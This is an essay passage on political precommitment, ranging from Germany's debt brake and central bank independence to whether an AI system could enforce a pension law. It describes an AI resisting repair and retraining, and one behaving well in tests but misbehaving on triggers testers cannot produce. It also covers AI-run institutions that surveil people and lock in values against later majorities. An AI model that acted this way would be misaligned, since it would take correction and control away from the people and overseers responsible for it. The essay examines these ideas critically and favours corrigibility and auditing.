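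Germany put its formula in the constitution. The "debt brake" of 2009 limited the federal government's deficit, adjusted for the economic cycle, to 0.35 per cent of national income from 2016. Changing it takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The limit hardly restrained the government at first, because the federal budget was in surplus until 2019. Parliament then used an emergency clause to suspend it every year from 2020 to 2023. The limit did restrain the government in November 2023, when the constitutional court stopped it from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic credit into a climate fund. The coalition spent the next year quarrelling over the resulting budget gap and collapsed in November 2024.

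Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats won the following election after campaigning to keep the debt brake. Within weeks Merz proposed to exempt defence spending above 1 per cent of national income and to create a €500 billion fund for infrastructure outside the limit. Parties likely to block this had won more than a third of the seats in the new parliament, so Merz and his partners brought the change before the old parliament, which was still legally in office. The constitutional court refused to stop them. The old parliament passed the change on 18 March 2025 by 512 votes to 206, with 489 needed, and the upper chamber approved it three days later.

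The designers of the supermajority rule had expected it to make politicians wait for broad public agreement. The rule worked as written, but it gave politicians a reason to hurry, because voters had just elected a parliament in which the required supermajority would be missing. Supporters could fairly argue that Europe's security had changed, and that a country should be able to arm itself without waiting for a balanced budget.

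### A contract in code

One way to try to stop politicians from rewriting a formula is to put it in a program that runs without them. Ethereum is a network of computers that keep a shared ledger of payments and run programs on it. The DAO, which opened on 30 April 2016, was an investment fund made up of such programs. Under its terms, the code took priority over any description of it in words. Investors put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency.

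Because of a mistake in the code, the program paid out a withdrawal before it updated the person's balance, so a second request made in between would be paid from the same balance. On 17 June an attacker used this to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's rules kept the money frozen for several weeks, which gave people time to argue about whether to reverse the transfer. Some said that the attacker had only done what the code permitted and that a reversal would destroy the whole point of Ethereum, while others considered it ordinary theft.

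In an informal vote, 87 per cent of the ether cast favoured a reversal, but holders of only about a twentieth of all ether took part. On 20 July most of the network switched to new software that moved the money to an account from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and continued the old ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money.

Users undid the theft by choosing to run different software and to treat the new ledger as the real one. Nobody broke into the program, and it never failed to execute. The investors' agreement to be bound by code had lasted 81 days. Those who thought it should still bind them could keep using the old ledger, but citizens who disagree about a pension age have no such option.

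### Independent central banks

Central banks have the longest record as delegates. Early evidence seemed to strongly favour making them independent. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, had average inflation of about 3 per cent. In Spain, New Zealand and Italy, where governments had much more control over the central bank, inflation averaged between 7 and 9 per cent. Countries with independent banks did not grow more slowly or have more unemployment.

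Sánchez-Cuenca cites 1992 research by Alex Cukierman and colleagues, who found that inflation in poorer countries depended more on how long central bank governors actually stayed in office than on the legal rules. But high turnover might be a result of inflation as well as a cause, since governments may dismiss a governor because prices are out of control.

The problem of reverse causation applies to the laws too. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might have kept inflation low under any arrangement, and might have created an independent bank because they hated inflation. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that both the independence and the low inflation came from a financial sector strong enough to insist on them. If he was right, a country without such a lobby would gain little by copying the law.

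Later studies have not settled the matter. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) studied 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found lower inflation where central banks had more legal independence, especially in democracies. Philipp Baumann and colleagues (2021) used methods designed to separate cause from correlation and found no strong support for the claim that years of independence necessarily reduce inflation.

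The effects of interference are somewhat clearer. Thomas Drechsel used records of meetings between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials, and the history of Richard Nixon's pressure on the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by about 7 or 8 per cent without any lasting benefit to the economy. Turkey made its central bank legally independent in 2001, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan removed three of its governors between 2019 and 2021 and pushed for lower interest rates. Annual inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022, though energy prices also contributed.

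Even where independence works, it can do more harm in some economies than in others. Sánchez-Cuenca reports Peter Hall's argument that a central bank can restrain wages by threat alone if a few large unions bargain for everyone, because each union knows that its own demands will provoke higher interest rates. Where thousands of firms bargain separately, no single firm's restraint makes a difference, so the bank has to cause actual unemployment before anyone believes its threat.

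In 1995 the economist Bennett McCallum raised a more basic objection, which resembles Hobbes's argument but concerns a delegate. Rogoff had proposed appointing a conservative central banker, and other economists had proposed a contract that would penalise the banker for inflation. McCallum replied that such proposals move the commitment problem without solving it. A government that cannot be trusted to keep inflation low cannot be trusted to enforce the contract either, because when it wants surprise inflation it will also want to waive the penalty.

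Rogoff's answer, that revoking a charter takes time, has some force against McCallum. But it depends on the legislature being slow, and a president who can dismiss the delegate can act without the legislature.

### Dismissing the delegates

The United States tested the legal protection of independent bodies in 2025 and 2026. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 and allowed the president to remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, and Congress gave similar protection to the heads of many other agencies. In 2025 President Trump dismissed two commissioners without alleging misconduct, on the grounds that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

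On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for the president by six votes to three. As the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the majority held that the commission exercises executive power and that the constitution gives the president control over those who exercise it. The dissenters warned that presidents could now dismiss the heads of agencies that regulate nuclear power, energy and consumer product safety.

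The commissioners lost their protection because the Supreme Court, which had enforced it for ninety years, changed its view of what the constitution allowed. Congress had not repealed it. A commitment that depends on courts to uphold it also depends on whoever appoints the judges.

The Federal Reserve did better. In August 2025 Trump tried to fire one of its governors, Lisa Cook, after another official accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the bank. She denies the accusation. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the bank's 111 years. On the same day as the trade commission ruling, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to leave her in office while the litigation continues.

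The opinion is partly a history of precommitment. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that it became almost worthless, and Congress realised it would have to "tie its own hands" by placing the power to create money elsewhere. The First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, and the Second, chartered in 1816, had directors whom the president could not control. The majority relied on this tradition to treat the Federal Reserve as an exception. It also reasoned that if any alleged misstep were enough for dismissal, knowing this would weigh on a governor when she voted. A threat can therefore undermine a delegate's independence even if nobody carries it out.

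Cook won on narrow grounds. The Court held that she had a right to notice of the charges and a chance to respond. It did not decide whether the alleged fraud would justify removing her, so the president remained free to try again with a proper process. In October 2026 he set up a committee to investigate her, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) names the president's chief economic adviser as one of its three members. On 17 November Cook's lawyer announced that Cook would not attend the committee's December hearing, and called the process a front for a decision already made.

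So far the law has given Cook more than fifteen months and forced the president to state a reason that judges can examine. That is closer to Rogoff's slow revocation than to a commitment that cannot be broken. A new American body created to set the pension age could not count on even this protection. It would have no tradition going back to 1791, and if the courts decided that it exercised executive power, the president could dismiss its members at will.

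### What lasted, and who undid the rest

The cases that reached a clear test differ widely in how long they held.

| Commitment | Adopted | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Bank of the United States | 1791 | Charter lapsed in 1811 | Congress, by not renewing it |
| Second Bank of the United States | 1816 | Renewal vetoed in 1832 | President Jackson |
| Tenure of federal trade commissioners | 1914 | Ended in 2026 | President Trump and the Supreme Court |
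| Tenure of Federal Reserve governors | 1913 | Still standing, by one vote | |
| American deficit targets | 1985 | Loosened in 1987, repealed in 1990 | Congress, by ordinary majority |
| Swedish pension balancing | 2001 | Softened in 2009, still in force | Parliament, by ordinary majority |
| German debt brake | 2009 | Suspended 2020–23, loosened in 2025 | Two thirds of an outgoing parliament |
| The DAO's code | 2016 | Reversed after 81 days | Most of the network's users |

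These well-known cases cannot show how often commitments survive, because they are not a representative sample. But they give little reason to think that the height of the legal barrier determines whether a commitment survives. Changing Germany's rule required two thirds of both chambers, yet it lost much of its force after sixteen years, while Sweden's could be changed by an ordinary majority and has lasted for twenty-five. The Swedish parties had designed the pension system together, and any party that abandoned it would have had to find the missing money some other way. American deficit targets had no comparable group with a stake in keeping them, because every member of Congress gained from an exception for some favourite programme.

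The fate of the two early banks also bears on Madison's dispute with Jefferson over laws that expire. In 1811, opponents of the first bank could end it by blocking renewal, without needing a majority for repeal. Chief Justice John Marshall later wrote that the financial troubles that followed convinced even the most prejudiced opponents that the country needed a bank. Congress chartered a second bank five years after it let the first one lapse. An expiry date may thus bring some years of disorder, but it lets people learn from doing without the commitment and choose to take it up again.

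Outright repeal was rare in these cases. Sweden changed how it measured its funds, Germany declared emergencies and then exempted a category of spending, and an American president targeted the officials. The invented country's parliament could get round its two-thirds rule in similar ways. In the twelfth year, the 60 per cent who want builders to retire earlier cannot change the pension age, but they could pass an ordinary law that pays builders a "work injury allowance" from general taxation for the three years before they reach it. Parliament would then be deciding when builders stop work, even though the AI system still set the pension age.

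## Could an AI system hold a people to its decision?

Parliament could pay for its builders' allowance because nobody had both the authority to rule that it was an early pension under another name and the power to block it. Elster doubted that a society has anyone outside it who could do both. An advanced AI system looks like a candidate because it could interpret the pension law as well as apply it, would not have to win elections, and could run for twenty years without a change of staff.

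### How AI could make an institution last

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues in detail that this could work on a far larger scale than pensions. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could then build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. The result would be lock-in, a state in which some feature of society is very unlikely to change for a very long time.

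The founders of such an institution would first record what they want. Written law does this badly because its writers can't be asked about new cases. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers, for example, what they would have thought about a technology they never imagined. With AGI, the founders could discuss hard cases with an AI system until it understood what they meant, then store the whole system to be consulted whenever a new case came up.

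Keeping the stored system intact is the easy part. Suppose each copy of a digit has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and the institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, the chance falls to about one in a hundred million. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far enough apart that one earthquake could not damage them all.

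Someone also has to carry out the founders' wishes. Rulers have always depended on people with their own aims, and some regimes have fallen because the army joined a coup or stood aside. AI systems could replace soldiers, clerks and engineers. Designers could test these systems beforehand in simulated emergencies, and might be able to read their reasoning directly.

Even a perfect copy of an AI system may change its aims as it learns, and a working system has to keep learning. To counter this "value drift", Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping the original untouched. Before a hard decision, the institution would start several fresh copies of it, brief each one differently and compare their answers. It would often reset the systems that do daily work, and have copies with less experience check those with more. If some argument kept unsettling the copies, the institution could accept a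 safe compromise, keep its systems away from that argument and, at the extreme, halt progress in philosophy.

The institution would also have to survive its enemies. This part of the argument rests on the assumption that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power. It would then have the resources to have an AI system watch every person, though it would probably need to do much less. It might be enough to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

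### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Nobody had solved it in 2023, and the methods are still imperfect at the end of 2026. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in needs only an easier version of the problem, because the systems would not have to be smarter than people, and a dominant institution could ban its rivals' systems and so use slow, expensive methods to check its own. But they are less sure of the steps on alignment and drift than of those on storage and defence, and a country that wanted to bind itself would be relying on the less certain steps.

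Their other main condition is power. For the longest-lasting institutions, they imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set one up and arm it. A pension law would need far less, but the AI system would still need enough power to enforce it. To block the builders' allowance, the system would need a veto over the budget. If parliament responded by abolishing the veto, the system would need some control over the treasury's payments, and if ministers sent the police to the data centre, it would need some control over the police. The powers that the people hand over bind them to their decision, and AI only makes the holder of those powers more reliable. Committing to one policy can require handing over control of much more than that policy.

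Finnveden and colleagues do not predict that any of this will happen, and they allow that almost nobody may want to build an institution that its founders could not later change. They also do not recommend it, since locking in bad values could be a catastrophe. They find it plausible that an institution should be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For example, an AI system could prevent a coup and still let the population change the system by voting.

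One of their more speculative suggestions is that groups that disagree but can agree on a compromise might design AI systems that embody it, then give those systems the power to enforce it. This would answer McCallum's objection to penalties that a government must impose on itself, because the government would no longer do the punishing. But the parties would have to hand over that power while they still agreed, and trust that they had built the systems they intended to build.

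They also point out that an institution could become stable gradually. People might work to make it stable for a few decades, then find that most of the effort was in setting it up and that a few more centuries would take little extra. In the pension country, once the system is running and workers have planned around it, extending it for another twenty years might be easier than adopting it was.

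### No officials to dismiss, and none to refuse

Politicians have often escaped a commitment by dismissing the people who carried it out, or by threatening to. An AI system has no career to protect and doesn't retire. If designers have solved alignment, it also has no ambition to stay in office, an ambition Germany's central bankers may have had.

But officials who can refuse orders also protect people from their rulers. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Armed police and militia were waiting for them, but the local commanders let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Automated police would remove that protection, whether the order they enforced came from a dictator or from a majority who had since died.

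Unlike a formula, an AI system can also judge events that nobody foresaw. The DAO's code paid out to an attacker because it could not distinguish theft from an ordinary withdrawal. A stored interpreter could have told the difference. It could also judge whether parliament was using the builders' allowance to evade the pension law or to deal with a real problem of injury at work.

The system would make that judgement itself, so it would resemble Spinoza's judges more than Ulysses' crew. Suppose the law requires it to share the cost of pensions fairly. In the twelfth year, after reading a decade of health records, the working system concludes that fairness requires builders to retire three years earlier. The institution starts a fresh copy of the original to check whether the working system has drifted or learned something.

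Finnveden and colleagues list several signs of drift. The new conclusion may plainly contradict what the founders wrote. A less informed copy of the system, given a short and faithful summary, may be sure that the new version has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken. Or the answer may change with the order in which the copies hear the evidence. These checks are sensible, but they don't settle the pension case. The founders wrote only "fairly", so the new conclusion doesn't plainly contradict them. If the less informed copy objects, the system may have drifted, or the copy may object only because it hasn't read the health records. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the line between learning and drift depends on the goal. When the goal is vague, whoever designs the check decides where that line falls.

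### Mistakes that the system would preserve

Error correction protects a copy against damage but does not fix mistakes in the original. If the voters misjudged what manual work does to people's bodies, five copies on five continents will preserve the misjudgement. Bulgaria's constitution-makers shared the public's hostility to the Turkish minority, and a system that learned what they meant by talking to them at length would have learned that hostility too.

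The designers may also fail to build what the founders asked for. Testing reduces this risk, but a system might behave well in every test and badly in some situation that it can recognise but the testers cannot produce. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of a system that misbehaves only when shown the factors of a number so large that nobody knows how to find them. For a pension system, the equivalent might be ten years of real budgets, which are hard to fake. Finnveden and colleagues suggest close supervision whenever something unprecedented comes up, along with tools for inspecting the system's internal workings. They think such tools would more likely than not become good enough eventually, if an institution were willing to pay for them.

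People can find and repair faults in an ordinary agency. A system strong enough to hold a people to its decision would resist repair of its faults as firmly as it resisted changes to the commitment, and people would find it hard to tell which it was protecting. Anyone on Ulysses' ship could see that the crew were following his orders, but citizens who saw the system refuse to lower the pension age could not tell from the refusal whether it was carrying out the founders' decision or malfunctioning.

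### Who can retrain the system

Hobbes thought that a ruler who can repeal a law isn't bound by it. The power to retrain an AI system is like the power to repeal a law. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), the political economist Andrew Hall makes this complaint about Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. In January 2026 Anthropic published a revised "constitution", a long document about how it wants Claude to behave. Hall admires the document but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at any time.

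Anthropic foresaw part of the danger and asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Hall replies that the company could simply train Claude to approve of everything it did, so the document "contains its own override". He compares the company to Frederick the Great, who believed in religious tolerance and a free press but left no structure that would hold his successors to them. Hall also asked what would happen to Anthropic's values after a stock market listing or a change of leadership. The company went public in November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest listing ever.

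Hall addresses the objection that companies already have boards, shareholders and regulators to restrain them. He thinks a developer whose systems could outthink its regulators might escape all three. He also recognizes that a company that restrained itself alone might lose to less careful rivals, so he suggests that it promise to accept outside review once its rivals do the same. As a first step, he proposes an external board of five to seven members with access to safety evaluations and perhaps the authority to delay any deployment by 90 days. Like Rogoff's slow legislature, such a board could not permanently stop a determined company, but it would give everyone else time to notice what the company was doing.

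Anthropic's own document also explains that the company chose the word "constitution" in the sense in which a person has one, meaning what Claude is made of. The company says it claims the final say because current law and custom make it responsible for Claude, not because it is especially wise. This is a fair answer to the complaint about the name, but it does not resolve the complaint about power, which is the one that matters to a country thinking of using such a system.

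In the pension country, someone has to hold the power to retrain the system, or its mistakes will be permanent. If an ordinary majority in parliament holds that power, the members who want a lower age for manual workers can have it by the end of the month, and the two-thirds rule no longer constrains them. If the supplier holds it, the people have bound themselves to a company whose staff could change how the system interprets "fairly" without anyone amending the law.

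The best arrangement is probably to require the same two-thirds vote for retraining as for repeal, and to let outsiders verify that nobody has cheated. The law could publish a digital fingerprint of the approved system, a short code calculated from its files that changes if anyone alters them. Auditors chosen by different parties could then check the running version against it. They would also have to approve security updates and monitor the incoming data, because false life expectancy figures would change the pension age without any retraining. This seems workable, and is similar to how countries guard ballot boxes. But it depends on auditors who stay honest and courts that back them, so much of the outside enforcement would still come from people.

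### Binding and correction

Ulysses asked his crew to put his earlier orders above his later ones, and developers currently ask nearly the opposite of their models. They want corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction, retraining and shutdown by the humans responsible for the system. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic lets Claude object to an instruction and decline to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, but does not want it to lie, sabotage work or copy itself elsewhere to avoid correction. In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI rules out self-preservation and evading shutdown as goals for its models, and adds that commitment to an earlier version must never interfere with following a later one.

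Nobody can yet verify that a model's values are sound, so the companies have good reason to make sure people can correct them. But a delegate that always serves the people's current wishes cannot hold them to an earlier decision.

Still, a corrigible system doesn't have to obey everyone. Suppose the pensions minister rings the technicians in the twelfth year and asks for a lower pension age. The minister has no authority to change it, so the system refuses. Later, two successive parliaments vote by two thirds to end the arrangement, which they have the authority to do, and the system complies. If it had refused them too, it would have been refusing every order, which corrigibility rules out. Much of the apparent conflict is therefore about who counts as the humans responsible. A release rule, the procedure by which a people can end or change its own commitment, can state this in advance.

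The remaining conflict is about force. If someone steals Claude or trains it without authority, Anthropic wants it to withdraw its help and become passive, but even then not to resist retraining or shutdown. Homer's crew refused to untie Ulysses and also tied him tighter. A system built to Anthropic's standard could refuse to help an angry majority that took control of it unlawfully, but nothing in the system would stop them.

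If the pension system malfunctions and starts paying people who have died, engineers must be able to switch it off that afternoon, without waiting for two parliaments. But a majority could then call a high pension age a malfunction and switch the system off to avoid it. To make this pointless, the law could keep the last published age in force whenever the system is off, until two thirds of two parliaments change it. Engineers could then stop the system freely, because stopping it wouldn't lower the pension age. I think this is the right design, but it has an odd consequence.

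Parliament is just as bound when the AI system is switched off, so it is the law that binds parliament, and the system only does the calculations.

Anthropic expects to let AI systems act more freely as people gain reasons to trust them. But it considers giving AI systems irrevocable power over high-stakes matters a much larger step, which it wants to avoid for now wherever possible. A people that wanted an AI system to enforce a decision against its own later majorities would be asking for that larger step.

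### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government has made a real but much smaller attempt to shield official decisions from temptation. Its AI system Diella began as a chatbot in January 2025, and on 11 September Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet. According to the Tirana Times (2025), it was to oversee all public procurement, and Rama promised that it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), described its main task as assessing each bid independently. The plan is more like the wax in the ears of Ulysses's crew than the ropes that bound him, because an AI system has no use for money and so bribes cannot tempt it.

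Diella has no legal power. The president's decree made Rama responsible for it. When 39 opposition members of parliament challenged the arrangement, the Constitutional Court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reports the court's holding that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, or change who answers for them. The court also found that the decrees created no new ministry, according to the summary of its published reasoning in Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026). Rama won the case because Diella isn't legally a minister. Since he is in charge of it, it can't hold him to anything.

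The problem of who controls the system has also arisen in practice. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at Albania's National Agency for the Information Society, which built Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The accusations don't concern Diella's own work, but a *New York Times* report, reposted by Alfapress, raised the worry that someone could program such a system to ignore evidence of corruption. Even a system that can't itself be bribed does little to keep tenders honest if bidders can bribe the people who maintain it.

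There is no public sign that Diella has decided any tender. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Gazeta Telegraf's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi* reports that in November 2026 Rama was advertising Diella's help with 19 services on the state's online portal, where it guides people from finding a service to filling in the forms.

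His plans for procurement are less clear. Around 10 November he told a forum in Paris that the aim was procurement done entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. A week later, in a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. Diella would compile a file on each business from more than 40 public registers and supervise the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids.

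In the same speech, Rama said that directly negotiated contracts without prior notice had fallen from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the previous year. If his figures are right, Albania had removed a good deal of temptation before Diella had any part in tenders. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quotes him as also promising that losing bidders would be able to check the process by hand, page by page, and that a human would still make the decision. These safeguards are sensible, but they leave the decision with the same kind of official he had promised to take it from.

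## Whose decision counts, and who interprets it: Waldron and Kis

In Albania an official still chooses the winning bid. If a country gave such choices to an AI system instead, it would have to settle whose idea of a good decision the system should follow. In the pension country, the founding majority and the majority in the twelfth year have different ideas of a fair retirement age, and if the law's only standard is "fairly", its wording suits both. Jeremy Waldron thinks that comparing a people to Ulysses hides both this conflict and the power of whoever interprets the founders' words. His book *Law and Disagreement* (1999) is about courts and bills of rights, but its objections apply to AI systems with little change.

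### A later majority with another view

Waldron objects that a people is unlike Ulysses, who is clear-headed at one time and bewitched at another. A people consists of many individuals who disagree all the time, mostly calmly and in good faith. A legislature can vote for something the constitution's framers would have opposed without anyone having lost their senses. As Kis summarises the objection, there is "just a change in the distribution of views". Nothing marks the earlier majority's opinion as the people's real one. Judges who overrule the later majority are in no better position, since they also disagree and settle the matter by voting.

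Waldron accepts that peoples sometimes panic, but thinks a compulsory delay would deal with that and still leave the final decision to a majority. He also objects to assuming that later majorities will oppress minorities. *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002), a review essay on his book, traces this objection to his view that saying people have rights credits them with the ability to think morally and see beyond their own interests. On that view, it is strange to distrust the same people when they vote.

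Krzysztof Pelc, a professor of international relations at Oxford, likes to ask his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. He opens an essay, adapted from a lecture he gave in November 2025, with the same question. It is a good question because the same man gives both orders. Homer's sailors could tell from the ship's position when to stop listening to their captain, because Circe had warned of one danger at one place. Without such a warning, they would have had only the sequence of the two commands to go by, and Mao's aide would have been wrong to trust the earlier one.

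Some political temptations do have a recognisable sign. The University of Oxford's *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture*, the announcement of Pelc's talk, gives the example of leaders who print money before an election. An observer can find the timing suspicious without a view on how much money there should be. The governments that kept postponing the higher pension age showed the same sign. The majority in the twelfth year did not, because it put its position to voters before the election and won.

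Perhaps the earlier decision deserves to prevail because of how people made it. González-Ricoy describes the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's view that democracies make law in two ways. On rare occasions, citizens argue about fundamentals at length and reach wide agreement. The rest of the time, most of them pay little attention while their representatives trade favours. Ackerman holds that decisions made on the rare occasions should restrain ordinary politics. This argument doesn't assume that anyone is mad, and it gives Pelc's sailors something to look for. But it favours the pension law only if the founding vote was such an occasion, and the country may have argued about pensions more thoroughly in the election campaign twelve years later.

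Waldron distinguishes popular sovereignty, a people's right to choose its form of government, from democracy, which is one of the forms it can choose. He imagines a people that votes to experiment with dictatorship. Democratic principles might be a reason to let them do it, he says, but the dictatorship would still not be democratic. In *Who Will Decide Ulisses' Future?*, Coelho Neto and Fontes draw a related point from his work, that officials may later apply a legitimately made commitment in undemocratic ways. A referendum can therefore justify setting up the pension system without showing that the system governs democratically afterwards.

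### From an exact order to an abstract principle

Constitutional judges have a great deal of discretion, unlike Ulysses' crew, who only carried out the instructions he had given them. Drafters write phrases such as "equal protection" partly because they cannot agree on anything more specific, so judges must decide what the phrase requires in each case. Waldron thinks this objection holds even if moral questions have right answers, because a judge can still only impose an opinion about what those answers are. He argues that scientists who disagree at least share methods for testing their claims, whereas each moral view has its own theory of what counts as a good reason.

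*Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* considers whether ordinary legal technique could narrow the judges' choice. The text is too general to do so, and evidence of the drafters' intentions would still leave many questions for the judges. Precedent does constrain a judge, but it holds her to the opinion of earlier judges.

The Canadian philosopher Wil Waluchow accepts that judges develop the law and thinks this is an advantage. In *Constitutions as Living Trees* (2005), he defends the view that a rights charter's meaning develops case by case, as the common law does. People who know that their own judgement is fallible can reasonably want another body to review it, and he sees considerable truth in the Ulysses metaphor. But he rejects readings that treat a charter as a set of fixed precommitments. A charter that develops may well embody wiser judgements than one that doesn't, but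 it fits the Ulysses metaphor less well, because later majorities end up restrained by a century of judicial opinion.

An AI system would face the same choice. It could keep consulting an untouched copy of itself from the founding year, as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests. It would stay close to what the founders meant, but the builders could ask why the founders' opinion should count for more than theirs. Or it could keep learning, and its reading of "fairly" would increasingly be its own.

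The difference between readings of a law can be large. Suppose the law tells the system to set pension ages that share the burden fairly. Office workers start work at 23 and live to 86 on average, while builders start at 18 and live to 80.

| Reading of "fairly" | Office workers retire at | Builders retire at |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone retires at the same age | 66 | 66 |
| Everyone can expect 18 years of retirement | 68 | 62 |
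| Everyone works for 45 years | 68 | 63 |

A reasonable person could defend any of these. The founding voters may have had different readings in mind when they supported the law, and if so, even careful study of their intentions would not produce a single answer.

### Do AI systems read the same words alike?

Experiments suggest that it would matter which AI system a country chose, because capable systems can interpret the same principle differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests in which two legitimate values conflicted and put them to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They scored each answer by how strongly it favoured each value. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

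Some of that divergence arose because the companies train their models on different rules. In another part of the study, three models judged whether answers complied with the same document, OpenAI's Model Spec. Their agreement was about 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had looked for hard cases, so the result doesn't show how often models would disagree about routine ones, but deciding what builders deserve is also a hard case.

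How a question is put can matter as much as which model answers it. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not Ready for the Bench*, asked models how legal texts applied to given facts and varied only the format of the question. The change could lead the same model to a very different conclusion, so a pension minister who controlled the wording of the annual question might partly control the answer. The models' answers also correlated only weakly or moderately with people's.

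In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had a panel of models apply written rules to 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. Rewriting the ambiguous rules made the panel significantly more consistent. In a separate test, giving the models instructions on how to interpret a rule, much like the conventions courts use to read statutes, also did. But someone has to write those instructions, and a single sentence telling the system to equalise years of retirement would move the builders' pension age from 66 to 62.

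These experiments used older models, and later systems may be less sensitive to wording. Greater capability alone is less likely to make them agree on what fairness requires, since very capable people still disagree about it.

### Kis's reply

Kis grants Waldron that a people differs from Ulysses in both respects. He then points out that the same objections would count against elected parliaments. Representatives are a tiny fraction of the citizens, and most citizens may disagree with a law that most representatives support. Representatives also don't take orders from voters, who expect them to act on their own convictions. Jean-Jacques Rousseau concluded that a people that lets representatives make its laws has put itself into servitude. Waldron wants to defend parliaments, so he needs an account of self-government that allows for disagreement and independent judgement. Kis thinks such an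 account may allow for courts as well.

Kis's own account has two conditions. The citizens as a body must rule their officials "in the final analysis", a phrase he borrows from Ronald Dworkin, and the laws must treat each citizen with equal concern and respect. If the laws systematically discriminate against some group, the community has split into rulers and ruled, whatever voting procedure it uses.

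Kis keeps the outline of the Ulysses story but changes the reason for binding. Some procedures are more likely than others to reach correct decisions, so a people can have reason to bind itself to a better one even if its members will be just as clear-headed later as they are when they bind themselves.

His main example compares parliaments with referendums. A theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet seems to favour referendums, because under its assumptions a larger group of voters is more likely to decide correctly. If voters judge independently and each has a 51 per cent chance of choosing the right one of two options, a majority of 1,001 voters will be right about 74 per cent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98 per cent.

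Kis objects that the theorem assumes voters stay equally reliable as the electorate grows. One voter in an electorate of ten million will almost certainly not change the result, so most people sensibly don't spend a month studying pension finance. Uninformed voters often err in the same direction, so their mistakes don't cancel out as random ones would. For example, they notice public services more readily than the taxes that pay for them, so they ask for more services than they would if they saw the full cost. If each voter's chance of being right falls to 49 per cent, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and the majority in an electorate of 10,001 is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

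People can make similar errors about moral questions. Kis thinks any reasonable citizen can understand these questions given enough information, but that people find it hard to judge the interests of those who live differently. His example is same-sex marriage, which many heterosexual voters could not assess fairly until they had learned what such partnerships mean to the people in them. Representatives have more reason than ordinary voters to learn about other people's interests. Public affairs are their job, they can buy expert advice with public money, and each of their votes has a realistic chance of affecting the outcome. They also compete for office, which gives them a motive to listen to groups beyond their usual supporters.

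Kis answers the objection from disagreement with the case of a citizen who has lost a vote and is sure that the decision is wrong. If a more reliable procedure was available, she can reasonably suspect that the majority kept the worse one because it favours them. If the procedure was at least as reliable as any alternative, she has evidence that the others were trying in good faith to treat her as an equal. She can then regard the decision as her community's own without agreeing with it. This argument rests on the quality of the procedure, so it gives the founders no extra authority for having decided first.

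Kis uses a similar argument to move from parliaments to courts. Representatives want to keep their seats, so they sometimes defer to voters they know are mistaken. They may do so in good conscience if they believe the other party would do more harm. Kis thinks a democracy can tolerate the occasional bad policy that results, but it can't accept violations of a citizen's rights as easily, because these undermine self-government. Judges whose jobs don't depend on votes can correct such violations, and anyone with a legal claim can bring it to them, however small the group she belongs to.

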